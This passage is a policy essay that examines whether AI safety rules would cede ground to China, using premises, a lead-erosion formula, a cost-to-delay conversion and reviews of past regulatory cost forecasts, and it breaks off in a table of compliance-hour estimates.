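# Testing the claim that a safety rule would cede ground to a rival

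## The argument that a safety rule helps a rival

Opponents of a safety rule often argue that a government or company should reject or weaken it because it would help a rival that does not have to obey it. Companies make this competitor-based argument about foreign companies, states about neighboring states, and great powers about each other. The rival might gain sales, production, a research lead or military capability.

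The argument was central to a dispute in Washington in September 2026. On September 12 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but did not want the country to "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China."

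Johnson was less clear about which measures would make the United States lose its edge. On CNN that Sunday, he said that "China will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later he made a narrower claim, telling reporters that a moratorium would hand China the advantage. He said that AI companies could regulate themselves, but also that the country needed independent auditors and transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). A moratorium and an audit requirement impose very different delays, so evidence that a moratorium would let China catch up does not show that an audit requirement would.

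The AI version of the argument often uses four terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run these models, which in practice means data centers full of specialized chips. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Distillation and open weights matter to the argument because they let a rival obtain part of what a leader has built without repeating all of the work.

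### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. The rule binds one side and leaves the rival free.
2. Obeying the rule costs money or time.
3. That cost turns into lost ground.
4. The rival is able to take the ground.
5. Losing the ground does more harm than the rule prevents.

Politicians rarely state more than one or two of these. "Whoever wins AI wins," for example, is a claim about how much an advantage in AI matters, and it doesn't address whether any particular rule would lose that advantage.

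The premise that a rule is one-sided is usually the easiest to assert. When Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." But China has its own AI governance program, as Garekar noted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), so whether the rival is free of a comparable burden needs to be checked. Some rules also cover foreign companies, because they apply to anyone who sells in a market.

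The cost of safety rules varies widely. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company." It warned that the stronger protections needed for more capable models might not be as affordable. A company may therefore be able to afford a precaution at one level of capability but not at the next, and the general claim that "regulation is expensive" is little help in estimating the cost at either level.

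People who argue that a safety rule helps a rival most often skip the step of showing that the rule's costs would lead to lost ground. A firm can pay for compliance and keep its customers. A delay can also shrink a leader's lead by less than the length of the delay, because followers learn from leaders. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors who reject the race metaphor, gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which does more computation before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1. If followers depend on the leader to that degree, slowing the leader slows them too. Arbel and Tokson also give the strongest counterexamples to their own view, which are stealth aircraft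 and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips. Leads in those technologies have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can pick up from a published paper.

A rival short of chips may be slow to use an opening that a safety rule gives it, or unable to use it at all. Chinese labs have limited compute, partly because of American export controls on chips and partly because they lack capital. Brookings compares the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. These limits weaken the argument but don't refute it, because a rival can also gain ground through lower prices or wider adoption of its products.

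Evidence can answer all of these questions, at least roughly, and a clear "no" to any one of them defeats the argument. The comparison of harms, however, is a value judgment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it openly when he said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Facts about how likely and how bad an accident would be are relevant to that judgment but do not settle it. Two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about how many months of lead they would give up to make a catastrophe somewhat less likely. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they object that people who talk of a race treat that lead as worth any sacrifice, even though governments weigh costs against benefits for prescription drugs,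 toxic chemicals and cars.

### Who has used it

The argument is older than frontier AI. In the 1970s, American drug makers said that slow federal approval was driving research and new medicines abroad. In the 1990s, software companies said that limits on exporting strong encryption gave the market to foreign vendors. In the early 2000s, European chemical producers made much the same argument about REACH, the European Union's chemicals registration law.

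China became the rival in the technology version of this argument in the late 2010s. In 2017 its government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that limits on American companies' work on facial recognition and similar technologies would leave them "behind Chinese competitors" that faced different rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument from then to 2024, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

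By 2025, politicians in Washington routinely cited competition with China when discussing AI. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused for safety it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations." An industry association defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as important in the race against China. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere." His warning supports the premise about what is at stake but doesn't oppose any rule, and someone who accepts it could still vote for mandatory testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar position in September 2026, saying that labs should answer for what they create and that the country should stay ahead of China.

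Opponents of state AI laws make a similar argument, but they warn that companies will move to another state rather than that China will get ahead. In the fight over California's SB 1047, OpenAI suggested that companies would leave the state to escape the bill, Fortune (2024) reported. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called this a "tired argument" and pointed out that the bill covered any company offering services to Californians, so moving its headquarters would not exempt it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, said the act could cause a "flight of AI developers" from the state, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) said that it and other bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in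 AI." Encode, an advocacy group that supported the act, answered that opponents had predicted the same exodus over New York's laws on children's online safety, health privacy and the right to repair electronics, and that it had not happened. This reply is useful because it checks earlier predictions against outcomes, but it would be stronger with a count of firms or jobs before and after each law.

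Companies also apply the reasoning to themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to bring the risks from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, but Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. To explain the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up "less safe," because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview with Time, quoted by Firstpost, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors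 are blazing ahead."

The same policy lists two situations in which the excuse would no longer apply. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own work as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it promises to delay until it can do the same. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, which is a serious weakness. Still, it has stated what would change its mind, which few people who invoke a rival do.

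OpenAI adopted a looser clause in April 2025 that lets it adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that before making any adjustment it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

### Both sides of the safety debate

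Opponents of regulation are not the only people who worry about ceding ground to a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down but promised that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI." The essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Amodei then told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. In the same article, Chinese experts dismiss both American camps as trying to contain China.

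The dispute over chip export controls shows that mentioning a rival does little to settle whether a restriction is wise. The controls restrict American chip makers and cost them sales. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Sacks has argued that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into building its own. Both sides want the United States to stay ahead, but they reach opposite conclusions about the controls because they disagree about how China would respond.

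### Why it deserves a test

Many of the people who make the argument stand to profit from it. Transformer lists the defense contracts, political spending and lobbying against state laws that have accompanied warnings about China. (The article discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic.) But a motive is only a reason to check a claim carefully. Drug makers had an obvious interest in faster approvals, but that has no bearing on whether new medicines reached patients sooner elsewhere.

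The serious reason to consider the argument is that a one-sided rule can move a dangerous activity without reducing it. The activity continues somewhere with weaker protections, and the danger may come back across the border. House Science Committee Democrats raised this objection to SB 1047 in a letter to the speaker of California's assembly. They wrote that California could restrict the release of modified versions of powerful open models, but someone could release the same versions in another state and Californians could download them. The bill would then do little to stop anyone inside or outside California from building a weapon. Wiener's reply about companies that serve Californians does not answer this objection. A state can impose duties on a business that wants its customers, but it has no seller to regulate when anyone can copy a file. Both sides may have been right about the different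 activities they were discussing.

If a rule does that, its supporters have accepted its drawbacks for very little safety, and they should want to be the first to know. Even people who dislike the race story grant part of this argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States "cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues." Bauschard then asks what it means to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long.

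## Turning the argument into a claim that can be tested

Most warnings about a rival leave out so much that no event could prove them wrong. "Whoever wins AI wins," for instance, gives no date and no measure of winning. To test such a warning, one first has to specify the rule, the rival, the ground that would be lost and the date by which it would be lost. The test also needs a baseline of what would happen without the rule. Without one, people can blame the rule for ground the rival would have gained anyway.

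### Rewriting a slogan

On November 18, 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that without a single federal standard for AI, China would "easily catch us in the AI race," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump warns against AI 'overregulation', backs one federal US standard* (2025). He was objecting to the growing number of state AI laws. The White House repeated the post a month later in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on an executive order against those laws. It also asserted two of the argument's premises, that state laws impose compliance costs and that they put American companies under restrictions "that their international competitors do not face."

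The slogan mentions a rival but doesn't specify a rule. The White House counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, but most bills never become law, and a failed bill costs an AI company little beyond lobbying. Testing the claim requires specific laws, such as the RAISE Act and SB 53, a similar law in California.

Trump compared state laws with a federal standard rather than with no regulation. The cost at issue is therefore only what companies would save by following one set of rules instead of several, and a strict federal standard could cost them more than the state laws it replaced.

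The phrase "the AI race" also leaves unclear what ground a country would lose. As Bauschard points out, one country could have the best model at mathematics while another has AI at work in more of its factories, schools and hospitals. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies are running several races and concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* separates competition over compute, models and applications. This matters because a rule usually affects one of these much more than the others. Safety testing applies to the few companies that train large models. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required schools, hospitals and employers that make decisions with AI to check their systems every year for discrimination.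 That could plausibly slow adoption, but it is hard to see how it would make the United States lose its lead in models.

In June 2026, David Sacks warned that overregulation could make America lose a lead of six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. This puts a number on the possible loss but still doesn't identify which rule would cause it.

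With the gaps filled in, Trump's slogan might read like this:

> If SB 53 and the RAISE Act stay in force through December 2027, the best Chinese model will match the best American one by then on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If a single federal standard had replaced both laws in January 2027, the best Chinese model would still be at least three months behind.

The first sentence is false if Chinese models still trail at the end of 2027. The second is harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the federal standard had passed. But it implies that the two laws delayed American companies by about three months or more, and training schedules, release dates and staffing records would show whether there was such a delay. If there wasn't, and China caught up anyway, something else was the cause. Trump might reject this version as too narrow,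 since he was also worried about laws that states had yet to pass. He could pick other laws and a later date, and events could still contradict the claim.

The choice of baseline can also cause errors in the other direction. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that today's gap matters less than what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. Development may also be interrupted without a slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A rule that prevented some of those setbacks would make up for part of the delay it caused.

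### Four routes to lost ground

A safety rule can cede ground to a rival by raising costs, causing delay, driving the activity elsewhere, or banning it while others remain free to continue. People who make the argument tend not to distinguish between these effects, although good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

When costs rise, a firm has to charge more, earn less or cut something. It loses ground only if customers leave or if the thing it cut was keeping it ahead. The evidence is in company accounts, prices and market shares before and after the rule, ideally compared with those of a similar firm the rule did not cover.

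Testing a claim about delay requires the dates when a product appeared in each country and when the rival matched it. The length of a mandatory wait is a poor guide to how much time a company loses, because other work continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

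The evidence for relocation is a count of laboratories, staff and investment in each place before and after the rule. Threats to leave are much weaker evidence. Moving also has to free the company from the rule, and Wiener argued that it would not do so under SB 1047. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) listed the factors that decide how much an American rule would favor foreign developers. Two that seemed particularly important were whether a laboratory can effectively move out of reach and whether the United States can apply its rules abroad.

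A ban has no compliance cost in the usual sense, since the firm stops the banned activity. Its effect on competition depends on whether producers elsewhere already supply what it bans, or soon could, and on whether skills and equipment at home would survive until the ban ended. The same is true of a moratorium while it lasts.

### Six questions

The table turns the premises and routes into six questions for any rule and any rival.

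| Question | Answer that supports the argument | Answer that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the rule bind only one side? | The rival can build or sell the same thing with no similar duty. | The rival must obey the rule to sell in the market, or already has one like it. |
| 2. How large is the cost or delay? | It is large beside the firm's budget or its lead. | It is small, or firms already do what the rule requires. |
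| 3. Can customers or activity move? | Buyers switch easily, or firms can leave and escape the rule. | Buyers stay, or the rule still applies after a firm moves. |
| 4. Is the rival close enough, and able, to use the opening? | It is just behind and has the money, people and equipment. | It is far behind, or lacks something it cannot readily get. |
| 5. Will the rival adopt rules or slow down too? | It carries on at full speed. | It passes a similar rule, or it depends on the leader's progress. |
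| 6. Is the rule large beside other causes, such as capital, energy, talent or chips? | The rule changes the gap as much as they do. | They change the gap far more. |

Questions 1 and 5 overlap, but question 1 is about the day the rule takes effect and question 5 is about the years after. A rule can start out one-sided and stop being so when other governments copy it.

On question 2, some rules barely slow anyone. Stein-Perlman puts incident reporting and clearer liability in this group, and adds that limits on publishing research or sharing model weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones. But if a rule doesn't slow the leading companies because they already do what it requires, it won't make them much safer either. Its value is then mostly in holding them to the practice and making less careful firms adopt it.

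Answering Question 6 shows whether the rule deserves the attention it gets, but it can't refute the argument by itself, since a small loss is still a loss. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without chip smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and direct sales of advanced American chips to China would reduce it to about 2. Alexander estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. On these figures, a person who cares most about the lead should worry about chips first. Small losses can accumulate, though, and Alexander grants that ten measures that each reduce the advantage by 10 percent might change the outcome of a close race.

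### How much of a lead survives a delay

Questions 2, 4 and 5 can be combined in one calculation. Suppose that without the rule, the leader would reach some level of ability in month T and the rival would reach it in month T + L, where L is the lead in months.

The rule delays the leader by d months, to month T + d. The rival may slow down as well, because it learns or copies from the leader. The spillover share, s, is the fraction of the leader's delay that passes to the rival, which now arrives in month T + L + sd. If the rival's own government also passes rules that delay it by r months, it arrives in month T + L + sd + r. The new lead is the rival's arrival date minus the leader's:

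Remaining lead = (T + L + sd + r) − (T + d) = L − d(1 − s) + r

In an invented case, the leader is 8 months ahead, a rule delays it by 3 months, 40 percent of that delay spills over to the rival, and the rival's own rules delay it by 1 month. The remaining lead is 8 − 3 × 0.6 + 1, or 7.2 months. The lead would be 6 months with no spillover and 9 months with complete spillover.

Setting the remaining lead to zero gives the longest delay the leader can take without falling behind, (L + r)/(1 − s). In the invented case, that is 15 months. Bauschard reports that Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. This is the formula with s and r both at zero, and it would allow 8 months in the invented case. With the same cautious values, a rule would have to delay American companies by six to nine months to use up the lead that Sacks described. If half the delay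 passed to China, the rule would have to delay American companies by twelve to eighteen months.

So a lot depends on s, which nobody has measured well for AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers make faster and larger gains than they could alone, and that once one of them has absorbed those gains, the others can copy from it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) replies that the effect is oversold, because outputs from American models are a helpful start for training a reasoning model but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation clearly helps but is far from the only factor. The essay *America First* shares Arbel and Tokson's view that slowing the leader may slow its followers, but it acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes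 measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American models.

Even that measurement would not quite give s, because tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown and American-derived, and they count smuggled chips and espionage as American along with distillation. A pause in American training would leave Chinese labs with no newer models to distill, but smuggled chips would keep arriving. The spillover share should therefore be smaller than the share of Chinese capability that has American origins.

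The type of rule also matters. A rule that delays public releases but lets research inside the companies continue could even increase the lead, because rivals have less to copy and the leader loses little.

The formula also simplifies by treating the delay as a single event, but a rule that adds a month of delay every year will have added three months after three years. It holds s fixed too, though s should fall during a long pause because a follower has less to copy as it catches up. The formula is therefore most reliable when the delay is short compared with the lead.

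It also assumes that the gap would otherwise stay at L. Parrack doubts that the gap should be measured in months, because the larger American advantage is in compute, at about nine to one. Parrack roughly estimates that a leading American lab could do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart at equal capability, which would let it win back lost time. Parrack also warns that theft of a model's weights could erase much or all of a lead overnight, with or without a safety rule.

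### Turning a cost into days

Many rules cost money and impose no fixed wait, so their cost has to become a delay before it can go into the formula. Suppose a rule raises the cost of training a model by a fraction c, where 0.04 means 4 percent. On the budget it had planned, the company can now buy only 1/(1 + c) times the compute it wanted. But the compute that goes into leading models grows every year by some factor g, so after t years it is gᵗ times as large. The company makes up its shortfall when gᵗ = 1 + c. Taking logarithms gives t = ln(1 + c)/ln(g), in years, and so:

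Cost as delay in days = 365 × ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

*Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth rate g at 5 since 2020. For a hypothetical rule that adds 4 percent to training costs, the delay is 365 × 0.0392/1.609, or about 9 days. If the rule also delayed the rival by 40 percent as much, the lead would shrink by about 5 days. Even a rule that doubled training costs would delay a company by only about five months, because compute now doubles in that time. The delay is longer when growth is slower. If compute only doubled each year, the 4 percent rule would cause a delay of 21 days.

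These figures assume that the company does not raise its budget to cover the cost, but it may well do so. Epoch AI finds that training costs are already growing 3.5-fold a year, and a company on that path could probably find another 4 percent. It would then spend more money but lose no time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. That may not last, because within a few years the top companies could hold so much of the world's supply that they can grow only as fast as total chip production.

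The conversion also uses compute as a stand-in for ability and counts only a company's spending. If engineers sit idle until an auditor signs off, that time has to be added to d separately, and it may exceed the delay caused by the spending. The formula is of little use outside AI. In an industry that barely grows, ln(g) is close to zero, so the formula converts even a trivial cost into years of delay. For drugs or chemicals, it is better to measure costs and delays directly.

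## Estimating what the rule will cost

A calculation of lost days is only as accurate as the cost estimate it uses. Governments, trade associations and think tanks have published cost estimates for AI rules, and their estimates for the same rule can differ widely. Making a rough estimate from the rule's text is a good way to find the assumptions behind the published ones.

### Building an estimate

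The first step is to estimate the baseline, meaning what firms would do without the rule. A company that already tests its models before release pays little extra when a law requires testing, apart from the cost of proving that it did. Regulators often misjudge the baseline. When the US Environmental Protection Agency limited toxic fumes from car paint shops, several manufacturers were already developing cleaner coatings with their suppliers, but the agency expected most plants to install much more expensive equipment (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, 2021). Current practice is only a guide to the baseline, however, because a firm can drop a voluntary precaution. Anthropic gave up one of its commitments in February 2026, so a law requiring it to keep that commitment might have cost it little before then and a great deal afterwards.

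The next step is to list everything the rule requires a firm to do and price each item. Staff cost is hours multiplied by the hourly wage, and the costs of equipment, computing time and outside auditors are added to it. If a firm has to wait for permission, the wait should be measured in days and used only in the delay formula, since converting it into money as well would count it twice.

California's assessment of a privacy rule is a typical example. The rule required businesses to assess the risks of how they handle personal information, including in automated decisions. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists assumed that a first assessment would take 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40, or $6,768 per business, and that later years would cost 15 to 30 percent as much. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have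 to comply. The first year would cost $89 million statewide if a quarter of them did, and $354 million if all did. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, objects that many small businesses would have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, the cost per business rises to $17,760.

The relevant figure for a claim about competition is the cost to each business, about $7,000 or $18,000, not the statewide total. A business loses customers because of its own costs, which don't depend on how many others have to pay.

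One-off costs need to be kept apart from yearly ones, and fixed costs from those that grow with the number of products. Let O be the one-off cost of setting up, Y the fixed cost of each year, P the cost per product and n the number of products a firm releases in a year. Then:

First-year cost = O + Y + nP

Cost in each later year = Y + nP

These sums mean little on their own. Dividing them by the firm's revenue shows whether it can afford the rule, and dividing them by its research spending shows how much research the rule might displace.

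The fixed cost of compliance is trivial for a very large firm but can put a small one out of business. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, reports language models' estimates of the work that New York's RAISE Act would require. They ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. That is less than 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year, and 28 percent for a start-up with $2 million. The start-up would be exempt, however, because the RAISE Act covers only large developers. Whether a rule threatens small firms therefore depends on its size threshold. When the feared rival is a foreign country's best laboratory, the firms that matter are usually the largest ones, which can easily absorb the cost of this kind of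 paperwork.

### How past forecasts turned out

Researchers have compared estimates of a rule's cost made before it takes effect with measurements made afterward, mostly for American environmental and workplace safety rules. The best-known comparison, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covers 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for three, where an estimate counted as accurate if it was within about 25 percent of the later figure. The other 11 estimates were not necessarily all accurate, because Harrington and colleagues had been unable to classify six of the 25 rules covered in their 1999 working paper.

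*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys of this kind. In each, more estimates were too high than too low, though sometimes by a narrow margin. For instance, the White House budget office had usable figures for 40 rules in 2005, and 16 estimates were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right.

EPA (2014) then reviewed the costs of five of its own rules in four case studies, which was difficult because comprehensive cost data were scarce. Capital spending under a rule for pulp and paper mills was 55 percent below the forecast. Two other rules probably cost at least some firms less than EPA expected. A rule on locomotive emissions probably cost more than expected for some types of locomotive, and the evidence on a rule for arsenic in drinking water was inconclusive. After EPA published interim findings in 2012, AGC, a construction trade association,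 said in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) that its own experience was "the exact opposite" and that EPA consistently underestimated costs, but the published comparisons give little support to that claim.

Later reviews are more cautious. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reported ten cost estimates that were too high and two that were too low. But nine of the ten came from two programs, efficiency standards for household appliances and loans to sewage plants. For the loans, the measure of cost was the amount plants asked to borrow, which they may have had reason to inflate. Fraas and colleagues, two of whom work at EPA, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. They could compare the estimated total cost with later evidence for only three rules. The estimate was probably too high for two and about right for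 the third, and they declined to say whether EPA's estimates generally run high or low.

| Review | Rules or comparisons | Too high | Too low | Accurate or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| White House budget office, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| EPA, 2014 (partial evidence) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 (total cost) | 13 | 2 | 0 | 11 |

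The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some cases twice. The budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, and EPA's five rules are among the 13 that Fraas and colleagues reviewed.

Unit costs, such as the cost per plant or per ton of pollution removed, also matter for competition. Harrington and colleagues found that EPA and the federal workplace safety agency had underestimated these about as often as they had overestimated them. Total costs came in below the estimates largely because a rule had less pollution to remove than expected, or because some firms did not comply. A firm that did comply did not get these savings. So the finding that regulators overestimate total costs is weak evidence that they overestimate the burden on any one company.

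Simpson also warns that unbiased cost forecasts can look too high. Suppose a rule has an even chance of costing 50 or 150. The best forecast is 100, which is right on average. The forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, and the average of those two ratios is 1⅓. A reader who saw only that average would conclude that the forecaster exaggerates. Counting how many forecasts were too high can also mislead. If most rules cost fairly little and a few cost a great deal, an unbiased forecaster will be too high most of the time.

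To get around this, Simpson fitted a line relating later costs to forecasts for the 18 rules with usable figures for both. Unbiased forecasts would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The fitted line had a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −0.09, both close enough that chance could explain the difference. But individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times as much.

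### Why the forecasts miss

The best-known cause of overestimates is that firms find cheaper methods than anyone expected. In the 1970s American regulators considered a strict limit on a toxic chemical in cattle, and one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers adapted and had to destroy only three. Power plant operators facing limits on sulfur dioxide found they could mix far more low-sulfur coal into their fuel than engineers had thought. Harrington and colleagues found overestimates for seven of eight rules that used market incentives, such as tradable permits or tolls, which leave people free to find the cheapest response. A rule that sets a goal and leaves the method open is therefore more likely to cost less than estimated than one that prescribes each step.

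Some of these savings came from delay. If an industry's protests postpone a rule by several years, engineers have time to find a cheaper solution, and the original estimate may have been about right for a rule that took effect at once. AI companies facing a rule with a short deadline might not see the same savings.

New technology can also fall short of expectations. EPA expected a new kind of ethanol, made from grasses and farm waste, to help meet its renewable fuel targets, but producers never made nearly as much as expected. According to Morgenstern, prices of the credits that fuel companies needed exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013, though those prices are an upper limit on the actual cost.

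In the review by Fraas and colleagues, wrong baselines affected eight of the 13 rules, and new technology affected six. Firms complied with ten of the rules in ways EPA had not expected. Incomplete compliance can also make a rule look cheap. Steelmakers spent far less than forecast on a 1970s standard for coke ovens, largely because many did not fully comply, which also left workers less protected.

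Regulators get much of their cost data from the industry they regulate. Firms may exaggerate on purpose, or they may quote the price of standard equipment because they don't want to pay engineers to find a better solution before the rule is final. Companies complain when an official estimate is too low, but nobody has the same incentive to complain when it is too high. Some agencies estimate the maximum cost to protect a rule in court. Agencies also often soften a rule at the last minute without revising the estimate.

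The reviews also have selection problems. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts to find cases, but still had to drop several rules because nobody had measured their later cost in detail. Eight of the 25 rules in their working paper used market incentives, which were rare at the time but which economists like to study. Power plants dominate later research because they have to publish detailed data. No review can include the rules that regulators abandoned as too expensive, so nobody knows how accurate those estimates were.

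For anyone worried about a rival, a bigger gap is that official estimates usually leave out managers' attention, disrupted production and innovation that never happened. Most later measurements leave them out too. Research on these hidden costs is mixed. One study of steelmaking found that each reported dollar of environmental spending was associated with up to $12 in total costs, while a study of 11 industries found only 80 cents, which suggests that firms saved money elsewhere. An accurate estimate of the compliance budget can still miss what a leading laboratory would lose if its best researchers spent a month answering an auditor's questions.

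### The fight over the EU AI Act

People began publicly disputing the cost of the European Union's AI Act soon after the European Commission proposed it in 2021. The law classes many systems used in hiring or credit as high-risk. A supporting study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that the main requirements for high-risk systems would add about €29,000, or 17 percent, to the cost of an AI system that takes €170,000 to develop. A firm might also need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking its own work, which the study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year.

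The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, used these figures to argue that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. It added that a small firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 percent of its profit.

The researchers replied that the center had misread their study. The 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total, and only to firms that were doing none of what the law required. If a tenth of AI spending falls under the rules, the 17 percent comes to 1.7 percent of all AI spending, and the €31 billion estimate falls to about €3 billion before accounting for what firms already do to comply.

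The reply was right about the total, but the figure for the small firm is harder to dismiss. It is roughly the study's highest set-up cost plus a year of upkeep, and a firm with no quality procedures that builds a high-risk system could plausibly pay that much. The cost is 40 percent of the firm's profit but 4 percent of its turnover. Neither percentage is much help in judging whether Europe would fall behind, since that depends on how many such firms there are and whether they compete with anyone outside the law's reach. The law applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so a European firm's foreign competitors would face the same duties there.

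### Asking language models for a price

In March 2025, Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies facing three rules: California's risk assessments, its rules on automated decisions, and a proposed federal requirement that developers of advanced models file quarterly reports. The models estimated how many hours complying with each rule would take in its first year.

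| Rule | Official hours per firm | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

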